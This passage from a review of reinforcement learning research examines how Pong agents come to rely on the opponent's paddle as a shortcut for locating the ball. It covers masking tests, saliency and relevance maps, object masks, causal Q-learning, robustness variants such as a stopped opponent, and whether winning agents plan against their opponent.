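on a court 100 units high, and the paddle reaches 10 units either way from its centre. With w = 0.1 the agent mostly follows the opponent, and with w = 0.8 it mostly follows the ball. The ball arrives at 80, and the opponent, slightly behind, is at 78.

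| Opponent's height in the agent's input | w = 0.1: paddle goes to | Result | w = 0.8: paddle goes to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (unmasked) | 78.2 | Hit | 79.6 | Hit |
| 50 (fill: middle of the court) | 53 | Miss | 74 | Hit |
| 0 (fill: zero) | 8 | Miss | 64 | Miss |
| 40 (frozen at an earlier height) | 44 | Miss | 72 | Hit |

The two agents are indistinguishable when the opponent is not masked. When the opponent is filled with 50 or frozen at 40, only the agent that follows the opponent misses, so these masks correctly identify which agent relies on it. When the fill is 0, both agents miss. A researcher who tested only the other agent would therefore conclude that it depends on seeing the opponent if they used a fill of 0, but not if they used 50.

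The paddle stops (1 − w) · |ball − fill| from the ball, and the agent hits the ball if this distance is 10 or less. For a ball at 80, the agent with w = 0.8 hits with any fill of 30 or more, while the agent with w = 0.1 needs a fill of about 69 or more. A fill of 75 would therefore not reveal that the w = 0.1 agent follows the opponent, because its paddle would go to 75.5 and still hit the ball.

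Averaging over many balls helps only partly. If the ball is equally likely to arrive at any height, a fill of 50 lets the agent with w = 0.1 reach 22% of balls and the agent with w = 0.8 reach all of them. With a fill of 0, the figures are 11% and 50%. Both fills rank the agents correctly, but the second agent, which takes four fifths of its decision from the ball, appears fully independent of the opponent with a fill of 50 and dependent on it for half the balls with a fill of 0.

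A better measure in this example is how far the paddle moves when the fill changes. Raising the fill from 40 to 50 moves the first agent's paddle by 9 units and the second agent's by 2. For any pair of fills, the paddle moves 1 − w units for each unit of change in the fill. Real networks are not this regular, but researchers can still vary the opponent's position and record where the agent goes, instead of choosing one fill and counting misses.

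The example also applies to the two Pong variants, one with an invisible opponent and one with a stopped opponent. A pixel agent has no entry for the opponent's height, so we can't know in advance what height, if any, an empty column represents in its network. If the empty column works like a 0, even an agent that mainly follows the ball could fail the invisible-opponent test. The stopped opponent is like the frozen row, because its paddle stays at a height that occurs in play. The fall from 16.0 to −12.6 against the stopped opponent is therefore stronger evidence of the shortcut than the larger fall to random play against the invisible one.

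### Why saliency maps had not revealed the shortcut

Earlier maps of Pong agents differed in what they marked as the ball approached. The 2018 blur maps marked little besides the agent's own paddle, while the importance maps by Delfosse and colleagues marked the ball and both paddles.

Only the 2018 agent had a memory, which could make up for a blur in one frame. It had also trained for twice as many frames. Training time may affect what a map shows, since *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attention in Pong reached the opponent's paddle earlier in training than the agent's own.

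The game version may have differed too. The 2024 agents played the version that randomly repeats actions, where an agent needs to know the ball's current height to keep correcting its paddle.

Memory alone does not explain the difference. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) mapped another strong Pong agent that received single frames and had a memory. They too made their maps by disturbing parts of the picture and recording the change in output. The maps repeatedly marked the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard, which were nearly dark in the 2018 account. Two agents of similar design can apparently learn to use different cues, unless small differences between the two mapping procedures affect the maps more than their makers assumed.

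None of these maps could have identified the shortcut anyway. In the invented example, a small change in the ball's height moves the agent's paddle by w times that change, and a small change in the opponent's height moves it by 1 − w times that change. Both effects are above zero for both agents, so a map amplified enough to show faint effects would mark the ball and the opponent for each agent. Even if a map marks the opponent brightly, the agent may be using the opponent's paddle either to find the ball or to choose a shot that the opponent can't reach. Delfosse and colleagues note that their own maps suggested the second explanation. Making the opponent invisible then ruled it out, because an agent that used the opponent only for aiming could still have returned the ball.

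The 2018 agent remains an open case. Nobody can tell from its maps whether it would have survived a stopped opponent.

### Removing the opponent from the input

A person who notices the suspicious comparison in a readable agent's tree can correct the problem by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The method also allows deleting only the vertical distance between the two paddles.

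The agents that Delfosse and colleagues retrained in this way received the same input whether or not the game drew the opponent's paddle, so hiding it could not affect their play. Their score on the normal game did not fall, which is the informative result.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried changing the reward instead of the input. In normal Pong, an agent has little to learn from at first, because moving at random produces a winning shot only about once every 2,230 steps. When they added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, beginning agents hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers say that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, but they report no scores for these agents on either variant. The extra reward makes the ball's height useful from the first step, before the agent has learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

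Both remedies require someone to know about the shortcut first. Training against the stopped opponent, as in the HackAtari study, has the same limitation, because its designers built the variant to break the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball.

### Masks that keep only the objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called OCCAM, which blanks out the background and keeps the objects. The opponent's paddle stays visible, so an agent could still learn to follow it instead of the ball.

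The experiment compared four kinds of mask with the ordinary grey picture and with a list of object positions. Object masks keep each object's appearance. Binary masks replace every object with a white box, and class masks give the box a shade for each type of object. Planes put each type of object in a separate picture. All agents trained with PPO on the normal game for 40 million frames, in three runs each. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results from 30 test games. The last column shows tests in which the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, as in training.

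| Input | Normal opponent | Invisible opponent | Stopped opponent | Stopped opponent, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey picture | 21.00 | Not reported | −4.38 | −7.06 |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 21.00 | 20.00 | 12.06 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 21.00 | 11.25 | 11.56 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 21.00 | 8.25 | 2.62 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 21.00 | 12.44 | 16.88 |
| List of positions | 21.00 | −20.88 | −21.00 | −19.25 |

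Every masked agent did much better against the stopped opponent than the agent with the grey picture did. Blüml and colleagues took this as evidence against the earlier claim that the problem calls for readable, symbolic agents. The list agent, which had the most symbolic input, lost every point.

It is less clear which mask is best, because object masks came first without random repeats and planes came first with them. The 95% intervals without repeats were also wide, from −2 to 20 for binary masks and −1 to 20 for planes. Each input had only three training runs, and the most likely explanation for the wide intervals is that some runs learned the shortcut and others did not.

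The agents with class masks won 21 to 0 when the opponent was invisible, but their return fell by almost 13 points when the opponent's paddle was visible and stopped. They evidently used the paddle when it was visible and relied on the ball when it wasn't. Since one cue can replace the other, a researcher who only hid the paddle would conclude that the agents didn't rely on it. Stopping the paddle reveals this reliance because it makes the two cues conflict.

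Blüml and colleagues think masks help because a picture containing only objects leads the network to use the ball. They base this on earlier work in which networks came to rely on the feature that was easiest to extract, whether or not it was the most informative. They also reason that a convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. But the agent with the grey picture had convolutional layers too, and Pong's plain court contains little to distract it.

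The ball may also stand out more against a blank background, much as enlarging it seems to have helped Neuwirth and Riley's agent. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the list agent received the ball's coordinates directly and still followed the opponent.

### Learning from a player that sees more

Li and colleagues studied how an agent that never saw the opponent could learn from recordings of a player that had seen it. The demonstrator was the strong agent whose maps marked the opponent and the scoreboard. The learner received the demonstrator's games with the left side and the top of the screen masked.

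Such recordings can mislead a learner that can't see the opponent. Suppose the demonstrator plays the ball to the middle of the court only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. Shots to the middle will nearly always win in the learner's data, so it will overrate them. Statisticians call the opponent's position a confounder here, because it affects both the demonstrator's choice and the outcome but is hidden from the learner.

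Causal Q-learning, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the usual Q-learning target for the action the demonstrator took:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

It gives every other action the worst outcome that could have followed:

target = r_min + γ · min max Q(s″, a′)

r_min is the lowest possible reward, which is −1 in Pong. The maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the minimum over the possible next observations s″. In practice, the algorithm samples several observations and uses the one with the lowest value. If the demonstrator chose an action in 90% of the situations that look the same to the learner, the algorithm gives 90% of the weight to the observed outcome and 10% to the worst case. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on the action's true value.

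Li and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps, in five runs.

| Agent | What it learned from | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Full screen | 20.8 |
| Causal Q-learning | Demonstrator's games, masked | 21.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Demonstrator's games, masked | −20.8 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with memory | Demonstrator's games, masked | −20.4 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Its own games, masked | −20.8 |

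The causal learner performed no worse without seeing the opponent. In videos of its games, it hit the ball into the corners, where the opponent's scripted paddle could not reach it.

The other agents' failure is weaker evidence about the opponent than it first appears. Li and colleagues found that the agent learning from its own masked games began to improve after about 3 million steps, so the visible part of the screen was also enough for ordinary learning to start, though more slowly. Part of the causal learner's advantage may also come from imitation. It assumes the worst about every action the demonstrator didn't take, which pulls it strongly towards the demonstrator's habits, and the main comparison does not include an agent that simply copied the demonstrator.

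Li and colleagues also contrast the demonstrator's saliency map with the causal learner's, which highlights only the ball and the learner's own paddle. Because the mask had already removed the opponent, the learner's map could not have highlighted it, so the contrast is not independent evidence.

### Winning without seeing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues' retrained agents and the causal learner all won at Pong without any information about the left paddle's position. An even simpler case is a short program that an automatic synthesis method produced, printed in *Code to Control* (2026). It estimates the ball's height five steps ahead,

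predicted height = ball height + 5 · vertical speed

and moves the paddle up or down if its centre is more than 4 units away from that height. Otherwise the paddle stays where it is. The program contains no reference to the opponent and has a return of 18.

The agents that failed against the stopped paddle seem to have used the opponent's position as a second indicator of the ball's position, and to have come to depend on it because it was available throughout training and almost always accurate. Heavy reliance on the left paddle therefore doesn't show that an agent needs to know what its opponent is doing. A high return in Pong is also not evidence that an agent takes its opponent into account.

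These results do not show that information about an opponent is worthless, because the causal learner already had the highest possible return against Pong's scripted paddle. An agent that also used the opponent's position to aim could not have scored more, and any advantage would appear only against an opponent that is harder to beat.

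## How reliance forms during training and differs between algorithms, 2024 to 2026

The stopped-opponent test shows that a finished Pong agent depends on the left paddle, but not when that dependence formed or whether a different learning algorithm would have avoided it. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) wanted to follow such changes through training in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*. Saliency maps are poorly suited to this because someone has to look at them one by one, so the researchers reduced them to one number per object. A larger team extended the method in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers call the number "attention", although it measures an object's influence inside the network, not where the agent looks.

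### One number per object

The method starts from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the network to the pixels. At each layer it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ xᵢ′w⁺ᵢ′ⱼ) Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of unit i, w⁺ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j (or zero if that weight is negative), and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the later layer. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2, its three inputs get relevance 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The later paper uses a slightly different rule, based on squared weights, for the last step to the pixels.

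The rule ignores negative contributions, so it can miss some kinds of reliance. For example, if the image of the left paddle mainly suppresses a shot that the opponent would return, the rule may assign the paddle little relevance even though the agent depends on it.

The researchers apply LRP twice. They first trace the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the set S of units that together hold at least 90% of the relevance. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels separately. The score of an object o is

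h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over a set X of test observations, k over the units in S, and p over the pixels of the object. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of pixel p to unit k. In words, we add up the relevance of the object's pixels for each unit, weight the sum by the unit's importance, and average over the observations.

The 2024 version averaged relevance over an object's pixels instead of summing it, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a ball has 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.05 each, and a paddle has 30 pixels with 0.01 each. The paddle ranks higher by sum (0.30 to 0.20), but the ball ranks higher by average (0.05 to 0.01). Comparisons between Pong's two paddles are safer than comparisons between the ball and a paddle, because the two paddles are the same size.

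The later version uses 50 observations, drawn from games played by ten untrained and ten trained agents. Every agent is scored on the same 50 at every stage of training, so any change in its scores must come from a change in its weights. The researchers accept an observation only if all objects are visible and none overlap, which may exclude some moments when the ball meets a paddle.

### Atari Pong under four algorithms

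*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO learn a policy and a value estimate from recent play. Deep Q-learning (DQN) learns action values from a store of past play, called a replay buffer. QR-DQN does the same but predicts a range of possible returns instead of their average. All the agents had the same network design up to the output layer.

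In Pong, most of the change in attention came early. Before returns had noticeably improved, agents attended less to the displayed scores and more to the ball and their own paddle. A2C agents at first attended more to the opponent's score than the other agents did, but the early changes were otherwise broadly similar under all four algorithms. The paper also plots attention to the opponent's paddle, but does not discuss how it differed between algorithms in the Atari game.

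By the end of training, each algorithm had its own typical profile of reliance. The researchers measured this with a rank-based statistic that is 0 if agents trained with the same algorithm are no more alike than agents trained with different ones, and 1 if the groups are completely separate. It was 0.80 in Pong and between 0.88 and 0.93 in the other games. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. Because the statistic uses only ranks, these values show that the differences were consistent, but not necessarily large.

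In A2C and PPO, the policy and the value estimate both use the last hidden layer, so training either one can affect the profile. A2C's early reliance on the opponent's score may therefore have come more from learning to predict reward than from learning to choose actions.

In Breakout, but not in Pong, the researchers tested whether such differences affect play. DQN and QR-DQN agents gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, and A2C and PPO agents about 20%. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost nothing. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence that the large difference in attention mattered. However, A2C and PPO agents gave some attention to the bricks and still played normally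 after the change, so moderate attention to an object does not mean that altering it will hurt play. These agents may have used the bricks' positions, for example, but not their colour.

Part of the difference came from the size of the replay buffer rather than the learning rule. With small buffers, DQN agents gave the bricks about as much attention as A2C and PPO agents did, and coped better with the new colour. With large buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each result is an average of only three agents. Findings about which objects DQN relies on therefore apply to DQN with particular settings.

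### Three Pong games with different rewards

To study the effect of rewards, the researchers wrote three of their own versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each. In all three, the first ball behaves as usual and is worth the usual points.

| Game | Second ball | Reward for the second ball | What happens at the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | – | – |
| Distractor | Yes | None | It bounces off |
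| Dual | Yes | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it | It passes through |

Ten agents per game, tracked through training, learned to attend to parts of the screen in the same order, starting with the displayed scores, then the ball or balls, then the opponent's paddle, and finally their own paddle. Their scores improved at the same time as their attention to their own paddle increased.

The opponent's paddle came before the agent's own, and its size can't explain this. A more likely reason is that the program places the opponent at the height of the first ball, which makes the paddle a second, larger marker of that ball, as in the shortcut that other researchers found in Atari Pong. Beylier and colleagues also counted which combinations of objects individual units in the last hidden layer responded to. The usual ones were balls alone, balls with the agent's paddle, and balls with the opponent's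 paddle. In units of the last kind, the response to the paddle could help the agent locate the ball or choose a shot. Neither paper tests this by stopping the opponent's paddle.

The researchers ran two further experiments, with three agents in each condition. When they doubled the size of the ball but not the paddles, attention to the paddles fell during training, whereas it normally rose slightly. The agents also learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. This fits Neuwirth and Riley's experience that an agent trained with a larger ball played better against people. However, LRP tends to give larger objects more relevance whatever the agent has learned. In the other experiment, only the ball moved faster. Attention to the agent's own paddle then rose above attention to the opponent's, and training took about 4 million steps. A faster ball leaves less time to correct the paddle's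 position, so the agent has more reason to track its paddle.

The final profiles of 50 agents per game matched the rewards. Baseline and distractor agents gave most attention to the first ball, and dual agents gave most to the second. The separation between distractor and dual agents was 0.97. The dual agents' preference makes sense because the second ball earns a point at every hit, while the first earns one only when the opponent misses. Distractor agents still gave some attention to the second ball, which earned them nothing.

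To check whether attention matched behaviour, the researchers tested 20 trained agents from each game on 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher attention score. Distractor agents sometimes went for the worthless ball, in line with the attention they still gave it.

This is a better check than most saliency studies contain, but it does not isolate the effect of reward because the second ball also moves differently in the two games. It passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual game and bounces off it in the distractor game.

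The distractor agents may also have confused the two balls. One is light grey and the other yellow, but the agents receive greyscale images, in which the usual conversion formula gives the balls a brightness of about 236 and 226 out of 255. An agent that can hardly tell them apart would attend to both and sometimes hit the wrong one, even without having learned that the second ball is worth pursuing. It could use the opponent's paddle to distinguish them, since only the first ball stays level with that paddle. This would be another reason to rely on the opponent's side that is unrelated to the opponent's intentions.

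As a control, the researchers trained 20 new agents per game with the colours swapped and found the same pattern of attention. Because the two greys are so similar, swapping them barely changed the agents' input. A stronger control would make the balls clearly different in brightness and test whether distractor agents then ignore the second ball.

### The same experiments with other saliency methods

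The researchers repeated parts of the work with gradient maps, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over 20 noisy copies of the picture) and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. In the custom Pong games, all three methods gave the same result as LRP for which ball received more attention in each game, though the difference between the balls was smaller.

The maps from the three alternatives put much more saliency on the agent's own displayed score than LRP's maps did. The researchers suggest that these blurrier maps assign some of the paddle's influence to the score when the paddle is near the top of the court. This is plausible, because the alternatives placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background. But the agents may also have responded to the score, and the researchers did not change the score in these games to find out.

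SmoothGrad was misleading in Breakout. It made the bricks look more important to the A2C and PPO agents, even though their play hardly suffered when the bricks changed colour. But the strong preference of DQN and QR-DQN for the bricks appeared under every method. Among Atari games, the paper reports results from the other methods only for Breakout and Space Invaders, so only LRP supports the differences between algorithms in Atari Pong.

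An experiment outside video games directly tested how a redundant cue affects attention. A simulated arm had to press one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent could find them from the positions of its joints without using their image. Agents trained with buttons that moved at random gave the image of the buttons significantly more attention than agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not conclusive. Removing the redundant cue in this way also made the task much harder, and the average performance score fell from 76.4 to −4.5.

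### Agents and people on simplified games

*Attention Trajectories* compared algorithms by looking inside the network, but in May 2025 Blüml and colleagues, a group centred in Darmstadt, compared them by changing the game. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on 17 Atari games and 32 variations, most of them meant to be easier than the original or equally hard. One variation removes the dangerous monkeys from the platform game Kangaroo, and another keeps the cars in Freeway still.

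The agents had trained only on the original games, usually for 200 million frames. Besides DQN and PPO, the comparison included three relatives of DQN (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. The researchers measured the change in performance as

PC = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the agent's scores on the original game and the variation, and R and R′ are the scores of random play on each. A value of −1, or −100%, means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play.

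People played 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They received £7 and up to £3 more for good scores. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers kept 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, though another passage gives 134. Both figures work out to about nine people per game.

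People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations, fell slightly on Bank Heist and clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Most agents' scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than 50% of its score on 10 of the 15. Its average score over the full set of variations still stayed above the expert human average. Agents that used object positions and readable decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15.

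### Results in the two-player games

The set contains three games with an opponent. In Pong, the variation stops the opponent. In Boxing, one variation colours the agent's fighter red and another switches the fighters' positions. In Fishing Derby, two anglers compete for fish, and the variation places the fish on different sides. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results for agents, and the average of the middle half of each person's results for people.

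| Game and version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, original | 19 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 19 | 20 | −15.2 |
| Pong, stopped opponent | −15 | −13 | −15 | 6 | −18 | −16 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, original | 92 | 77 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 95 | −2.8 |
| Boxing, agent's fighter red | −2 | −7 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 | −0.9 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 47 | −16 | 57 | 94 | 67 | 46 | Not tested |
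| Fishing Derby, original | 32 | 5 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 42 | Not tested |
| Fishing Derby, fish moved | −90 | −84 | −98 | 27 | 20 | −94 | Not tested |

When the opponent in Pong was stopped, five of the six algorithms lost 70% to 93% of their advantage over random play, while IMPALA lost about 10%. The shortcut is therefore a common but not inevitable result of learning Pong from pixels. IMPALA was weaker than most on the original game, but this can't explain its small loss, because C51 was even weaker and lost at least 70%.

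It is less clear what protected IMPALA from the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues point to how it collects experience and corrects its updates. In the main text, they report that IMPALA also had a more complex network than the other agents, which could be the reason instead. But in the appendix, they describe the PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, the network alone did not prevent the shortcut, because PPO failed with a similar one. Testing both learning methods with both networks would answer this.

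Two changes to Boxing test whether agents identify their own fighter by its appearance or its position. Every pixel agent fell to about the level of random play when its own fighter turned red, so all of them seem to have relied on its normal appearance. Switching the fighters' positions hurt most of them less. Agents trained on binary masks scored 96 on both the original game and the red version, but −65 with the positions switched. They saw the fighters only as white boxes, so they had probably learned which one was theirs from where it stood. An agent must identify its own fighter before it can use the opponent's position, so one that mistakes the opponent for itself will fail whether or not it can anticipate the opponent's moves.

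### A shortcut or poor adaptation

People find most of these variations no harder than the originals, so Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent that fails on them had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

The human results make it unlikely that the variations are simply harder for any player. They don't rule out poor adaptation by the agents, because people could learn during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A person whose boxer turns red, for example, can press a button to see which fighter moves. People also always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, so some of their improvement may be ordinary progress. A second group that played the original game twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

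The participants were also poor players of the two-player games. In Pong they lost heavily in both versions, and the rise from −15.2 to −12.2 could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap widely (−18 to −10 and −17 to −6). In Boxing they scored slightly below random play in both versions. The formula for performance change still gives them an improvement of about 53%, because their deficit shrank from 4.25 points to 1.99. They had almost no Boxing skill to lose when the colour changed, so their results can't show that a skilled player would have kept theirs.

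The meaning of a drop in performance therefore depends more on what the variation changes than on how well people play it. In Pong, an agent that followed the ball could still return it when the opponent stopped moving, so the failure is good evidence of a shortcut even without the human comparison. In the red boxer variation, the agents lost a colour that had reliably identified the fighter throughout training, so it had been sensible to use it. Their collapse shows that they depended on that colour and could not recover without it, but it does not show that they had misunderstood the game.

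Freeway is harder to classify. The player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars stopped, people's scores rose from 17.7 to 35.8 and IMPALA's from 33 to 35, but PPO's fell from 31 to about 8 and DQN's fell to 0. DQN and PPO may have learned to wait for cars to pass, and so kept waiting in front of cars that never moved. Waiting is a good response to moving traffic, so this would be poor adaptation, not reliance on a misleading cue. This explanation is a guess, but a recording of where the chickens stopped would test it.

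### JAXtari

The newest tool for making such variations is *JAXtari*, published in October 2026. It includes more than 45 rewritten games whose code researchers can edit, whereas HackAtari could change only a running game's memory. Researchers can change the rules before a game starts, or move and hide objects after each step. JAXtari's standard set of 15 games includes Pong and Tennis.

The developers trained PPO agents on the original versions of these 15 games and tested them on the modified ones. Performance fell on most modifications, including simplifications and visual changes that did not affect gameplay. They did not test people. They warn that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, so a lower score does not always mean the agent relied on a shortcut, and they recommend reporting different kinds of change separately.

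Experiments in JAXtari can't show what older agents relied on, because its games differ from the originals in small details of timing and collisions. The developers say that agents trained in one system do not transfer directly to the other. JAXtari's main advantage is speed. Training a pixel agent for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, and training one that receives object positions takes less than 17 minutes.

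That makes it practical to test reliance repeatedly during training. *Attention Trajectories* did this for Breakout, recolouring the bricks after every million steps. Running the same schedule in Pong with a stopped opponent would show whether returns start to depend on the left paddle when attention to it rises, and whether that dependence later fades under some algorithms.

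## What dependence on the opponent's side says about planning, 2019 to 2026

Repeated tests against a stopped opponent would show when a Pong agent comes to depend on the left paddle, but not why. The agent could use the paddle to locate the ball, to decide where to aim, or to predict what the opponent will do next. Only predicting the opponent involves planning, and the experiments on the paddle shortcut suggest that many agents use the paddle to locate the ball.

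### Four explanations for a winning agent

An agent that wins at Pong could be doing any of the following:

- Ball tracking: it moves its paddle to where the ball is going and ignores the opponent.
- Opponent as cue: it works out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.
- Aiming away: it tracks the ball and hits it to where the opponent is not.
- Anticipation: it tracks the ball, and it chooses its shot and its next position according to how the opponent will reply.

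Aiming away and anticipation both use the opponent's position to choose a shot, but they can lead to different shots. Let o be the opponent's position and y the spot the agent aims at. M(y, o) is the chance that the opponent misses, and W(y, o) is the agent's chance of winning the rally if the opponent returns the ball. An agent that aims away picks the y with the highest M(y, o). An agent that anticipates picks the y with the highest

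M(y, o) + (1 − M(y, o)) · W(y, o)

Suppose the opponent misses 40% of shots to the corner and 30% of shots to the middle. When the opponent returns the shot, the agent wins 30% of rallies after a corner shot and 60% after a middle shot. The agent that aims away chooses the corner. The agent that anticipates chooses the middle, because its chance of winning is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72 there and only 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58 in the corner. If the chance of winning after a return were the same for every shot, both agents would choose the same shots, and we could not tell them apart by their aim.

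### What each explanation predicts

Hiding one object at a time can separate these explanations if the researcher records, along with the score, the share of balls the agent returns, where it places its shots relative to the opponent, and where it moves while waiting for the opponent's return. It also matters when the object is hidden, because the agent has to reach the ball and choose a shot while the ball is approaching, but can only prepare for the next shot while it is moving away.

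The table shows what should happen if a mask hides one object in every frame of the stack, but only during one phase. These predictions are inferred from the four definitions, not taken from published results. They assume that the agent has no memory beyond the stack and that the opponent follows the ball loosely, so the opponent's paddle is a usable cue but the agent can't fully predict the paddle's position from the ball.

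| Hidden object and phase | Ball tracking | Opponent as cue | Aiming away | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own paddle, ball approaching | Fewer returns, poor placement | Fewer returns, poor placement | Fewer returns, poor placement | Fewer returns, poor placement |
| Own paddle, ball leaving | Less accurate positioning | Less accurate positioning | Less accurate positioning | Less accurate positioning |
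| Ball, approaching | Few returns | Most returns survive | Few returns | Few returns |
| Ball, leaving | Positioning stops following the ball | Little change | Positioning stops following the ball | Positioning no longer fits the reply |
| Opponent, ball approaching | No change | Fewer returns | Same number of returns, but shots no longer avoid the opponent | Same number of returns, but shots no longer take the opponent into account |
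| Opponent, ball leaving | No change | Positioning stops following the opponent | No change | Positioning no longer fits the reply, so the agent misses more of the next balls |

Any agent has to bring its paddle to the right place, so hiding the agent's own paddle does not distinguish between the explanations, and strong reliance on the agent's own side is not evidence for or against planning. Hiding the ball identifies only the agent that uses the opponent as a cue.

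Together, the two rows for a hidden opponent separate all four explanations. If the agent misses approaching balls, it was using the opponent's paddle to find the ball. If it still returns them but places its shots less well, it was either aiming away from the opponent or anticipating. An agent that only aims away does not need the opponent's position until the ball comes back, so hiding the opponent while the ball is leaving affects only an agent that anticipates.

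An agent with a longer memory complicates this, because it can store the opponent's position from before the mask appeared. A real agent may also combine several of these strategies.

Even an agent that matches the last column in every row may not be planning. Over millions of rallies, a network could learn a direct rule such as "if the opponent is low and the ball is steep, move up". This rule would produce the same behaviour as working out the reply, without representing the reply. Masks show which parts of the observation affect the agent's choice, but not how the network computes that choice from them.

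### Why a drop in score fits several explanations

A simple model of a rally shows how different failures can produce the same score. The ball is coming towards the agent, which returns it with probability p. The opponent returns each of the agent's shots with probability q. The agent's chance w of winning the point is then

w = p(1 − q) + pq · w

The first term covers rallies in which the agent returns the ball and the opponent misses. The second covers those in which both return it, which puts the agent back where it started. Solving for w gives

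w = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose every rally starts with the ball coming towards the agent, which hits the ball back with probability p = 0.95, while the opponent does so with probability q = 0.80. The agent then wins 79% of points. If it uses the opponent as a cue, hiding the opponent might lower p to 0.77. If it instead aims away from the opponent, hiding the opponent might make its shots easier to reach and raise q to 0.965. In either case, the agent would win 40% of points, and its episode return would fall from about 15 to about −7.

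An agent that anticipates would lose points both because its shots would be easier to return and because it would start from a worse position for the next ball. Unfamiliar input could cause the same drop in points, and only the separate measurements can distinguish the two causes.

### Why a scripted opponent gives little reason to plan

In the formula for anticipation, the opponent's reply matters only through the term (1 − M) · W. If a shot makes the opponent miss 98% of the time, this term can't exceed 0.02, so an agent that has found a nearly unbeatable shot gains almost nothing by considering what happens if the ball comes back. The scripted paddle's position also adds little to what the ball already shows.

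*Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Pong agent that perfected such a shot within a few million training steps, and compares it with two agents trained by self-play, Pool and Chainer. Pool played against randomly chosen recent versions of itself. Chainer played against its immediate predecessor and moved on to a new opponent each time it won by a wide enough margin.

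He and colleagues used linear probes to compare what the networks had learned. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. These probes predicted the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side, up to 30 steps in advance. They explained 41% of the variation in landing height for the agent trained against the scripted paddle, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. The typical errors were about 17, 15 and 14 pixels on a court 82 pixels high.

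The self-play agents therefore seem to represent the ball's future path somewhat better, but the comparison covers only one agent of each kind. The probe predicted the ball's landing point, not the opponent's behaviour, so ball tracking would explain the result just as well as anticipation would.

An earlier experiment is more directly about the opponent. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, trained two agents against each other in Pong and plotted their value estimates during a rally. At one moment the ball was moving upwards too fast for the right paddle to reach it, and the left agent's estimate was high before it had scored. The agent may have taken the opponent's position into account, or it may have learned only that a fast, steep ball often wins a point whatever the opponent is doing. One rally can't show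 which explanation is right. Q-learning can also produce such an estimate from the results of similar rallies, without any representation of the opponent's next move.

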